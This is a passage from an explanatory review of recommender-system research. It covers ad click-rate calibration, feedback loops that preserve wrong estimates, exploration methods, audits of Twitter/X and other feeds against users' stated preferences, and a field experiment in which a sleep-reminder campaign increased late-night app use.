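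In a 20-day live experiment, they recalibrated the scores just before the auction, using past ads that had survived the filters. The error fell to 3.1 and 2.3 points. The system showed 3.1% fewer ads in one region and 9.2% fewer in the other, mainly because it stopped showing irrelevant ads that had passed the filters on inflated scores. People clicked on a slightly higher share of the ads they saw and were less likely to return immediately after clicking. Revenue didn't change measurably.

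This experiment is unusual because its target was an ad's relevance to the search rather than clicks. Each label records whether the ad meets a set standard of relevance, even if nobody saw it. This label is probably closer to what the user wants than a click is, but it is still someone else's judgement.

### How a feedback loop protects an error

Suppose a feed is learning whether a user prefers topic A or topic B, judging by clicks. The true click rate is 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B, so B is better. The feed tries B 20 times. The probability that B gets at most one click is

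0.88²⁰ + 20 × 0.12 × 0.88¹⁹ ≈ 0.29.

In that case the feed estimates B's click rate at 0.05 or lower. Its estimate for A is close to 0.10, so it shows only A from then on.

After 10,000 showings, the feed predicts that people will click on A about 10% of the time, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and the prediction is correct. Its calibration on the items it shows looks excellent. But it ranks A above an item that people would click more often, and over those 10,000 showings it has missed about 200 clicks. More data won't correct the ranking, because all of it is about A.

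If B had been lucky and got five clicks in its 20 showings, the feed would have shown it more often, and its estimate would have fallen from 0.25 toward 0.12. Overestimates tend to be corrected this way because the feed collects more data on those items, but underestimates can last indefinitely. Selection therefore makes scores too high for some items the feed shows, while the feedback loop keeps scores too low for some it doesn't show. Recalibrating on shown items fixes only the scores that are too high.

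The feed had the information it needed to avoid this, but a feed that sorts by estimates alone doesn't use their standard errors. If B got one click, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.05, sixteen times that of A. If B got no clicks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the estimate would look perfectly certain after 20 showings. After about 700 showings, the chance that B still looked worse than A would be 5%.

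McMahan and Muralidharan show that calibration can't identify the right estimate even in a very small auction. Four ads have true click rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but the system gives them all the same estimate. The ads with lower click rates have higher bids, and the system shows every ad whose bid multiplied by the estimate covers the cost of showing it. With an estimate of 10%, it shows only the first ad, which gets clicks 10% of the time. With an estimate of 25%, it shows all four, and their click rates average 25%. Estimates of 15% and 20% also match the average click rates of the ads they cause the system to show. All four estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the lowest produces no net value, and the system won't correct it because it matches the observed click rate.

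The loop may also work less well for some people than for others. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how a model that is less accurate for some group of users gives them less relevant recommendations, so they respond less. The model may then have less chance to learn what those users want. Models trained on logs of these responses can underestimate how much people value niche subjects and little-known creators.

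### Two early models of the loop

Much of the later work builds on two simulations that make opposite assumptions about users. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose clicks change what they like, while *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models users whose tastes never change.

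Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind simulate a user who has a level of interest in each of 100 items and is more likely to click on an item the more it interests them. Each click on an item changes the user's interest in it by a small amount fixed for that item, and each time the item is shown without a click, interest changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. They call the process degenerate if interest can drift without limit from its starting level, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing an item forever.

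They then compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. All but the one that chose at random soon settled on the five items whose appeal grew most with clicks. The recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly moved those interests away from their starting point faster than two that had to learn from clicks. So a system can be entirely right about what someone will click on now while changing what they will want later.

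Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users and compared several common kinds of recommender with an ideal one based on each user's true tastes. When they trained the recommenders only once, similar users briefly became more alike in what they consumed, then less alike. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, similar users became more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, with no extra benefit. The users who lost the most benefit relative to the ideal tended to be those whose consumption had converged most.

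They also warn that the loop corrupts testing. Researchers often evaluate a new recommender on records from an old one, which favours new systems that resemble the old one. In the two-topic example, a new feed that correctly ranked B first would score poorly on the old feed's records, because they contain almost nothing about B.

### Does the loop narrow or widen what people consume?

More recent simulations start from real purchase and listening records, and their results seem to conflict. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used purchases by about 2,200 Amazon customers and found that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, while total demand became concentrated on fewer products. Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and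 colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, called the increase in individual variety illusory.

The 2026 simulation adds listening records from the music service Last.fm and runs for two simulated years, with eight kinds of recommender that retrain every month. It mainly varies the adoption rate, the share of choices that users take from the recommender instead of making on their own. By the end, users with higher adoption rates generally had more varied consumption. The effect was strong for music and mild for shopping. But at every adoption rate, each user's consumption became less varied over time.

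Simulated shoppers' choices narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when they ignored the recommender completely, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. A more likely cause is the model of unaided choice, which creates its own feedback loop by drawing 40% of the options from things the user has already bought often, 40% from things popular with everyone and only 20% from things new to the user.

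The natural way to measure a recommender's effect is to compare people who use it with people who don't over the same period. On that comparison, the 2026 results broadly agree with the 2025 ones, and "illusory" seems too strong. The results on total demand are more worrying. With one recommender, inequality between products, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%.

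Variety also doesn't show whether a recommender gave people what they wanted, or how confident its predictions were. These papers measure variety by how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they choose, so a listener who gives up ten mediocre artists for one favourite counts as narrowing. In the music data, one recommender made listening more even without introducing people to much new music.

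### Why advertisers care about calibration

Doubling every score in a feed that sorts posts by a single score doesn't change their order, but an advertising system needs the predicted click rate itself to be accurate. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) describes how automated bidding multiplies the predicted click-through rate (CTR), the share of showings that get a click, by the value of a click. Other software compares predicted with actual clicks to decide how fast to spend an advertiser's budget.

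Suppose a click is worth $2 and the model predicts a click rate of 5%. The system will bid up to 10 cents to show the ad once. If the true rate is 2.5%, each showing is worth only 5 cents, and the advertiser could overpay by up to $50,000 over a million showings. The advertiser can check this against its own accounts, so the platform has a strong reason to fix the error. When a feed overestimates how much someone wanted to see a post, no one is overcharged in this way.

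Recent publications suggest that platforms work hard on the problem, though they more often report improvements than absolute levels of error:

- Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that Meta uses in hundreds of models, not only for advertising. A model that predicts 10% for everyone may be right on average while the true rates are 5% in one country and 15% in another. Their method finds such groups automatically and corrects the predictions for each. Across more than 120 models it reduced calibration error in 86% of cases. They don't say how large the error was before or after in those models.
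- *GateSID* (2026) reports a month-long live test on a shopping platform. The older model underestimated clicks for every group of products, whether grouped by age or by number of past showings. The new model's predictions stayed close to the observed rates. So the errors in live systems don't always run toward overconfidence.
- *MARCO* (2026) comes from Meta's advertising system and predicts conversions, meaning that someone goes on to do what the advertiser hoped for, such as buying the product. It separates clicks into two kinds according to how likely they are to lead to one.

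*MARCO* shows that even an advertiser, who wants only a sale, can't treat all clicks alike. A user's own interest is harder to infer than a future purchase. Someone may click on an ad by accident or because its headline misled them, and a model that correctly predicts such clicks still scores perfectly on calibration.

Good test results may also not hold up in deployment. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* notes that researchers usually test click models on records drawn at random from the same days as the training data, whereas a live model has to predict clicks on later days. It cites earlier work in which two standard recalibration methods made calibration worse when tested on data from later dates. Somani and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because most published figures are for the score the model outputs, not the score that enters the auction.

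### Exploration: showing items in order to learn

The standard remedy for the feedback loop is exploration, which means showing some items because the system's estimates for them are uncertain, not because those estimates are the highest. In the two-topic example, suppose B got one click in its first 20 showings, and the feed has shown A 10,000 times and then adopts one of three common rules.

- With random exploration, often called epsilon-greedy, the feed picks a topic at random for a fixed share of showings. At 5%, it would give B about 250 of the next 10,000 showings, and would need about 28,000 to reach the 700 that would probably settle the matter. With a hundred topics it would need fifty times as many.
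- With an upper confidence bound, the feed adds a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as it shows the topic more. Under the version that Jiang and colleagues use, B's total would be about 1.22 and A's about 0.15, so the feed would show B at once.
- With Thompson sampling, the feed draws a plausible click rate for each topic from its current belief and shows the topic with the higher draw. If it began with no opinion about either, it would show B about 36% of the time at first, and more often as B's clicks came in.

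The last two rules work only if the system tracks how uncertain it is. They follow the same logic as the robot in the off-switch game, except that the system learns what users want by showing them something and recording how they respond, and users may never know they were being tested.

Exploration makes recommendations somewhat worse now in order to improve them later. If B's true rate were 0.08, 700 trial showings would lose about 14 clicks, far fewer than the 200 that the feed missed by not exploring. But a large platform has millions of items, most of which a given user won't like. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) treats how much to explore as a practical problem that depends on how many people visit and how often new items arrive, and notes that practitioners have little guidance. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that more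 exploration is welcome until performance drops sharply, and looks for the point where novelty stops being useful to the user.

Some evidence suggests that exploration is least welcome when a recommender has little data about a user, which is when it is most needed. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) used a language model as a stand-in for users to compare lists of ten recommendations with and without exploration. When the recommender had only ten of a user's past choices, the model chose the list without exploration 62% of the time. When the recommender had fifty, the model chose the list with exploration 61% of the time. By the paper's own account, these verdicts are no substitute for human ones.

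Most live tests compare one form of exploration with another. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes experiments on a short-video platform that serves billions of people. The platform already used models designed to explore, but it had trained them on how users had moved from one interest to another in the past, so they were still part of the feedback loop. The new method uses a language model to suggest unfamiliar interests and a second model, trained on user feedback, to choose among them. In live tests, its recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of the existing models.

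Long-term tests are scarcer. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias, in simulation or with live users, while the system kept retraining on its own results. More than half of these measured only performance, most often by click rate or a similar metric.

Exploration that learns from clicks can correct only errors about what people click on. Suppose people click on topic C 20% of the time and regret it. A feed that never explores might miss the topic, while one that explores well will find it and then show it constantly. Similarly, in a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, adding a little random noise to the recommender that had access to the user's interests made those interests drift faster, because the noise helped it find the items that clicks reinforced most.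 Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The most effective remedies they found were continuous exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items, which kept any single item from returning repeatedly.

### What simulated users can't show

A simulation can prove that an effect follows from certain assumptions, which is useful when the effect is surprising, but it can't show that real people meet those assumptions. In Jiang and colleagues' model, users' interests drift because each click changes them. In Chaney and colleagues' model, interests are fixed, and users know about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, which leaves little room for regret. Running either simulation for longer would not show which model is closer to real people.

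The same applies to claims about overconfidence. In a simulation, the programmer specifies what each user wants, so anyone can compare the recommender's estimates with the truth. On a real platform, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, interests are hidden and researchers need a proxy. If they use clicks, they repeat the recommender's own assumption. The arithmetic above shows that a feed can remain wrong about B forever, but not how often real feeds do, since that depends on how much they explore and how much people's options differ. Finding out requires experiments that change what real people see, such as one on sleep reminders, or ask them what they wanted.

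## Audits: what feeds amplify against what users say they want

Researchers can test a real feed by recording what it shows people and asking them whether they wanted it. This is one kind of algorithm audit, an investigation of a system through its outputs. An audit can show that a feed is wrong about what its users want, but usually not how confident the feed's model was, because auditors rarely see its probabilities. A post might rank first because the model predicted a 90% chance of a reply, or because it predicted 3% for that post and 2% for every other. The main sign of overconfidence in an audit is that a feed keeps ranking by engagement where engagement doesn't match what people say they want.

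### The tweets people got and the tweets they wanted

Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm over two weeks in February 2023 with 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was and whether it attacked the other side.

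The chronological tweets are a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow. If the algorithm's tweets are angrier than that baseline, the user's taste for angry accounts can't fully explain the difference. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much scores varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
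|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Both differences are small. If two bell curves lie 0.06 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds one from the lower about 52% of the time, and at 0.18 standard deviations it does so about 55% of the time.

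A chronological feed makes no guess about which tweets a user wants, yet the algorithm barely beat it on stated preferences and did worse on political tweets. But in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm was good at predicting or encouraging behaviour.

The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The baseline also partly reflects the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

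A later audit of the same platform, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), had milder findings. It tracked 243 users for three weeks in late 2023. After a week of observation, the study's software restricted each person to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for a week, then switched them to the other. The algorithmic feed showed less news, but its news came from sources that were less extreme, less in line with the user's politics and slightly more reliable. The team had predicted the opposite on all three counts. The two audits can both be right, because Wang and colleagues rated news sources while Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, and a tweet can link to a moderate newspaper with a furious comment. Still, it would be misleading to summarize the two audits as showing that the algorithm feeds people extremism.

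### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's selection, and more happiness.

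Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues warned in an earlier version of the paper that such a feed might reinforce echo chambers, and they made the point more mildly in the published version. When they broke ties by whether a tweet attacked the reader's opponents, instead of at random, those attacks became much rarer and the tilt toward the reader's own side disappeared. But that fix depends on a judgement about which tweets are bad for public debate, not on anything the user asked for.

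In research on Facebook, by contrast, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. A plausible explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex but favour their own political side on purpose. If so, a feed that reliably gave people what they say they want would reduce racial and religious bias but preserve political bias.

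The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. Nobody used the feed for a week and then reported on it, so the only measure of whether people wanted the tweets was the same set of answers used to pick them. The feed was therefore bound to match stated preferences.

### Comparing X's feed with its users' values

Asking about individual tweets is slow, and a person's answer may depend on their mood. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, instead asked people what they value in life. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to national figures for ethnicity, gender and party. They drew their questions from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition,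 achievement and pleasure.

A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed. The team then compared the posts by accounts a user follows with the posts that reached the user's "For You" feed. A value counts as amplified if expressing it makes a post more likely to reach the feed. For each person, the team correlated how important each of the 19 values was to them with how much the feed amplified it. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

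The posts of followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. For amplification, the average correlation was weak but negative, at −0.150. People chose accounts that fitted their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the less fitting posts from those accounts.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification by the feed | −0.229 | −0.041 |
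| Amplification, replication study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The replication supports the finding for Democrats. For Republicans the sign changed, so the safest reading is that the feed was roughly neutral toward their values. Users in both parties also thought the feed was closer to their values than it was. The average correlation between users' own values and their estimates of what the feed amplified was 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans.

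The partisan gap could exist even if X treated Democrats the same as everyone else. The feed amplified posts about rules, security and tradition and held back posts about caring, equality and nature. The comparison appears to use the same amplification figures for every user. If so, the algorithm would score worse for anyone who values caring above tradition, whatever their party and however well it had learned their habits.

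Values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants to read. A nurse who ranks caring first may open X for football jokes. Values can change, too. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users suggests that the feed can shift people's political opinions, according to a summary in Nature Asia, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026).

### The trouble with replies

Epstein and colleagues point to replies to explain why a system that learns from engagement would amplify posts that conflict with users' values, even though users like and repost what matches them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a 2% chance of a reply counts for as much as a 54% chance of a like. People often reply to object. If a user argues with a post about immigration,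 the system raises its estimate that the user will reply to such posts and shows more of them. The user then argues with more posts, which confirms the estimate. Because the reply predictions are accurate, they don't lead the system to lower the weight on replies.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Epstein and colleagues could label 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Ziv Epstein also mentioned other possible explanations, such as a larger supply of right-wing posts on X. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, overstates the result in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes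 and reposts, which went mostly to posts users agreed with, far outnumbered replies.

Stronger support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study by saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke. According to Bier, X multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by friends in the summer of 2026, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the reply predictor did promote ragebait, the engineers knew about it, and the 2024 figures may no longer describe the feed. The correction came from people who noticed the effect of angry replies, rather than from the model's own estimates.

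### Letting people set the ranking

If a feed's weights are wrong, users could set their own. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a tool that lets users do this with Schwartz's values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the tool ranks posts by the weighted sum. Someone who sets caring to 1 and power to −1 will see posts about looking after others at the top of the feed and boasts of influence at the bottom.

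In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time, while those who changed several recognised it 62% of the time.

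The 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights produced feeds whose order was almost unrelated to X's. The average correlation was 0.06, which means that 53% of pairs of posts would appear in the same order in both feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but the low correlation doesn't seem enough to show that. Ranking posts by length would probably also produce an order unrelated to X's, and that wouldn't be evidence of what anyone wants. X had also already selected all the posts before the tool reordered them. Participants had to recognise their feed but weren't asked whether they preferred it.

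The same experiment can be used to check the audit of X, because it recorded both people's values and the weights they chose for their feeds. The average correlation between the two was 0.39. People's general values therefore only partly predict what they want to see, and a correlation of −0.150 with those values is correspondingly weaker evidence about what they want.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied a few young American adults more closely in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants spent a minute scrolling through eight mock news posts and interacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but didn't engage with such posts significantly more. One participant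 recalled liking a conspiracy theory post and then getting many more.

Twenty of them then arranged a news feed for an imaginary young person with given political views. They put trustworthy sources at the top, and their feeds resembled a popularity ranking less than random orderings did. The feeds were about as politically mixed as the popularity ranking, so echo chambers look less inevitable than they did in the Twitter simulation, though these participants were choosing for someone else.

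This study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people who had none. Their criterion for a gap was also easy to meet. People counted as having one if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or less, and splitting the ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each only 1.25.

### Facebook, TikTok and YouTube

The best evidence from another platform comes from Meta itself. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that appeared between short videos and asked randomly chosen viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?" Viewers answered on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that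 when the rules marked something as a true interest, viewers agreed slightly less than half the time.

This comes closer than any outside audit to comparing a platform's guesses with people's answers, but it doesn't measure confidence. A precision of 48% would mean the ranking was badly overconfident if it treated each inferred interest as certain, but about right if it gave each one a 50% chance. Precision also means little without knowing how many videos match people's interests anyway. If the usual figure were 10%, 48% would be impressive. Meta was also introducing a replacement for those rules, so it had some reason to stress their faults.

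Researchers have mostly used bots to audit TikTok. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), each bot searches for a topic, watches 25 videos about it, waits a day and then scrolls through its "For You" page over 15 days while the researchers log what appears. This gives them tight control over the viewing history, but a bot has no preferences to compare with what the feed shows it. Even when a bot presses the "Not Interested" button, as in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), the researchers learn how the feed reacts to a signal, not whether a person would be satisfied. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also found that such audits reproduce poorly and that their findings soon go out of date.

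Exposure alone is weak evidence that a recommender has misjudged people, because a log of what they watched would look much the same if they had gone looking for it. On YouTube, for example, studies that Milli and colleagues review found that viewers often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, rather than through the step-by-step recommendations many people had suspected.

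### How engagement can rise while value falls

Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a platform with the best intentions could produce the gap between time spent and tweets wanted. The gap therefore does not prove that platforms care more about advertising revenue than about their users. In their model, a user has an impulsive part that reacts to the item on the screen and a reflective part that cares about the visit as a whole. They treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's real ones.

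Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective part while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive part, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, after food that makes people want another bite.

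The reflective part stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that it would like to leave, but it can't do so until an item fails to hook the impulsive part, which takes another p/(1 − p) items. Those extra items are worth nothing to the user and still take up time. So, as long as the user visits at all,

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

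Take a feed with v = 2 and W = 1 and change it in two different ways.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes to the starting feed raise the average visit from five items to nine, but one nearly doubles the visit's value to the user and the other removes most of it. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell the two changes apart, however many visits it records.

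If the feed becomes any more moreish than in the last row, a visit has negative value and the user's reflective part stops opening the app. The model's most distinctive prediction is therefore that if a platform kept tuning for engagement, visits would grow steadily longer until people suddenly quit, possibly including its heaviest users.

In the model, higher engagement can be a good sign, because some items are both more moreish and more valuable. Suppose each increase in p raises v by the same amount. Then the value of a visit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as visits lengthen from five items to about six, and falls to zero as they lengthen to about fourteen and a half. A feed tuned on early experiments, in which engagement and satisfaction rise together, could keep pushing engagement up well after satisfaction starts to fall.

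The Twitter audit fits the model, since people spent more time on a feed whose political tweets they wanted less. But the auditors didn't measure the value of a whole visit or track whether anyone quit, so the model is a possible explanation of their results that the audit didn't test.

### Are people's answers better evidence than their clicks?

All of this assumes that people's answers reveal what they want better than their behaviour does. Economists have usually assumed the reverse. A survey answer has no consequences for the person giving it, so people may say they want balanced reporting because it sounds respectable. They may also predict their own reactions badly, or get tired of the questions after a dozen tweets. On this view, a feed based on behaviour reflects what users want more accurately than their own answers do. The audit by Wang and colleagues gives this view some support.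 When they switched people between two quite different feeds, opinions of the platform hardly changed, which is surprising if one of the feeds was a very poor match for what people wanted.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) report the most direct test in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and how much they "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained one model to predict each kind of answer. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and each received either a random article or one chosen by a model. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend an article about a celebrity paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models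 would have recommended different articles.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the article whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't just reflect who picked what. People enjoyed the scandal more, and enjoyment is a good thing to want, but they also said that it did less for them and that they would pay less for a service that recommended it. Someone who distrusts surveys could object that "better off" is another survey question, and that people who think they ought to read about pensions will naturally report having benefited. The study also covered only one article per person, so it doesn't show the effects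 of a year of such reading.

Choosing between what people say and what they do is complicated by the fact that different behaviours suggest different preferences. On X, the accounts people follow and the posts they like and repost all match their stated values to some degree, and only their replies don't. Someone who trusts behaviour over surveys still has to decide which behaviour to trust, and has no obvious reason to give the most weight to the kind that disagrees with the rest. A system should be less confident about what the user wants where the signals conflict than where they agree. A feed trained only on clicks could not detect a conflict. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, it would have had only the click figures, 52% against 40%, and data from more readers would only have increased its confidence that people wanted the scandal.

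## Field experiments: wrong estimates that persist and preferences that move

Field experiments change what some randomly chosen people see and leave the rest alone, so they can show what would have happened with a different feed. An audit can't show this, because it only compares the existing feed with what users say they want. Field experiments also provide evidence on two effects that simulations had only made plausible. A recommender may keep a wrong estimate of what people want because it never collects the data to revise it, and it may change what they want.

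### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips of less than thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder.

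Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear. About 18.5% of the treated users received one, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

The campaign backfired. During that week, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the four in five treated users who never received a reminder. For users who received one because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues put the rise in late-night use at 93%. That figure probably overstates the proportional change, because it divides by an average that includes people who were never up late, while everyone who received a boosted reminder was already on the app in the small hours. The effect is still very large for one short video.

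The increase also outlasted the campaign. In the weekly figures, late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% higher a week later and still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, though some of those estimates are only marginally distinguishable from zero.

Two checks suggest that the bonus changed behavior only where it should have. About a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the campaign, and in this group treated and control users behaved alike. Time spent watching live streams, which the bonus didn't apply to, was also the same for treated and control users. Among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, treated users spent about 2% less time on it at night than control users. That difference could easily be chance, but the reminder may have worked as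 intended for some people.

### The inaction zone

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues propose a model in which the recommender had underestimated how much people liked celebrity videos. Call the users' true taste for such videos θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recommender's estimate m. The share of celebrity videos in the feed equals m, and people watch more the closer that share is to θ. Match quality is 1 − (θ − m)². New data pull the estimate toward the truth:

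new estimate = m + w × (θ − m)

w = (precision of new data) / (precision of new data + precision of old estimate)

Precision is one divided by the variance. A system that assigns higher precision to its old estimate gives less weight to new data. Changing the feed also takes effort, such as retraining or engineering work, so the platform changes it only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than some threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range within that threshold the inaction zone.

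Suppose the true taste is 0.6, the estimate is 0.2 with a precision of 9, and the threshold is 0.1. The feed shows few celebrity videos, so ordinary use produces data with a precision of only 1. The estimate moves to 0.24 and the feed stays the same. A campaign that shows more of these videos produces data with a precision of 9, which moves the estimate to 0.4. The platform then changes the feed, and match quality rises from 0.84 to 0.96. The new feed remains after the campaign ends.

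If the old estimate has a precision of 81 instead, the campaign's data move it only to 0.24, and the feed never changes. This system is overconfident in the same way as the robot in the off-switch game that underestimated its own error. But a high threshold can have the same result without overconfidence. If the precision is 9 and the threshold is 0.25, the campaign doesn't change the feed either. A feed stuck on a wrong estimate may therefore come from an overconfident system or from a company that finds updates expensive.

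The model also allows only one period of ordinary use to correct the error. In the example, a system that kept all its data would cross the threshold after four such periods. An error can last only if ordinary data are nearly uninformative or the system discards them.

### Did the recommender learn, or did the users change?

The platform assigned the bonus at random, so the experiment shows that the bonus raised use. Luo and colleagues rely on the contents of treated users' feeds to argue that the recommender revised its estimates, which the experiment doesn't establish because the platform didn't randomize whether the recommender learned from the campaign.

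In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, a rise from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. The share of anime rose by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. Categories that had often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans before the campaign tended to gain the most. Users don't choose their recommendations, so these shifts are reasonable evidence that the recommender responded to something.

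It is less clear that the recommender had discovered a neglected taste for celebrities, because celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may get more of whatever the feed usually offers at night, even if the recommender's estimate of their tastes hasn't changed.

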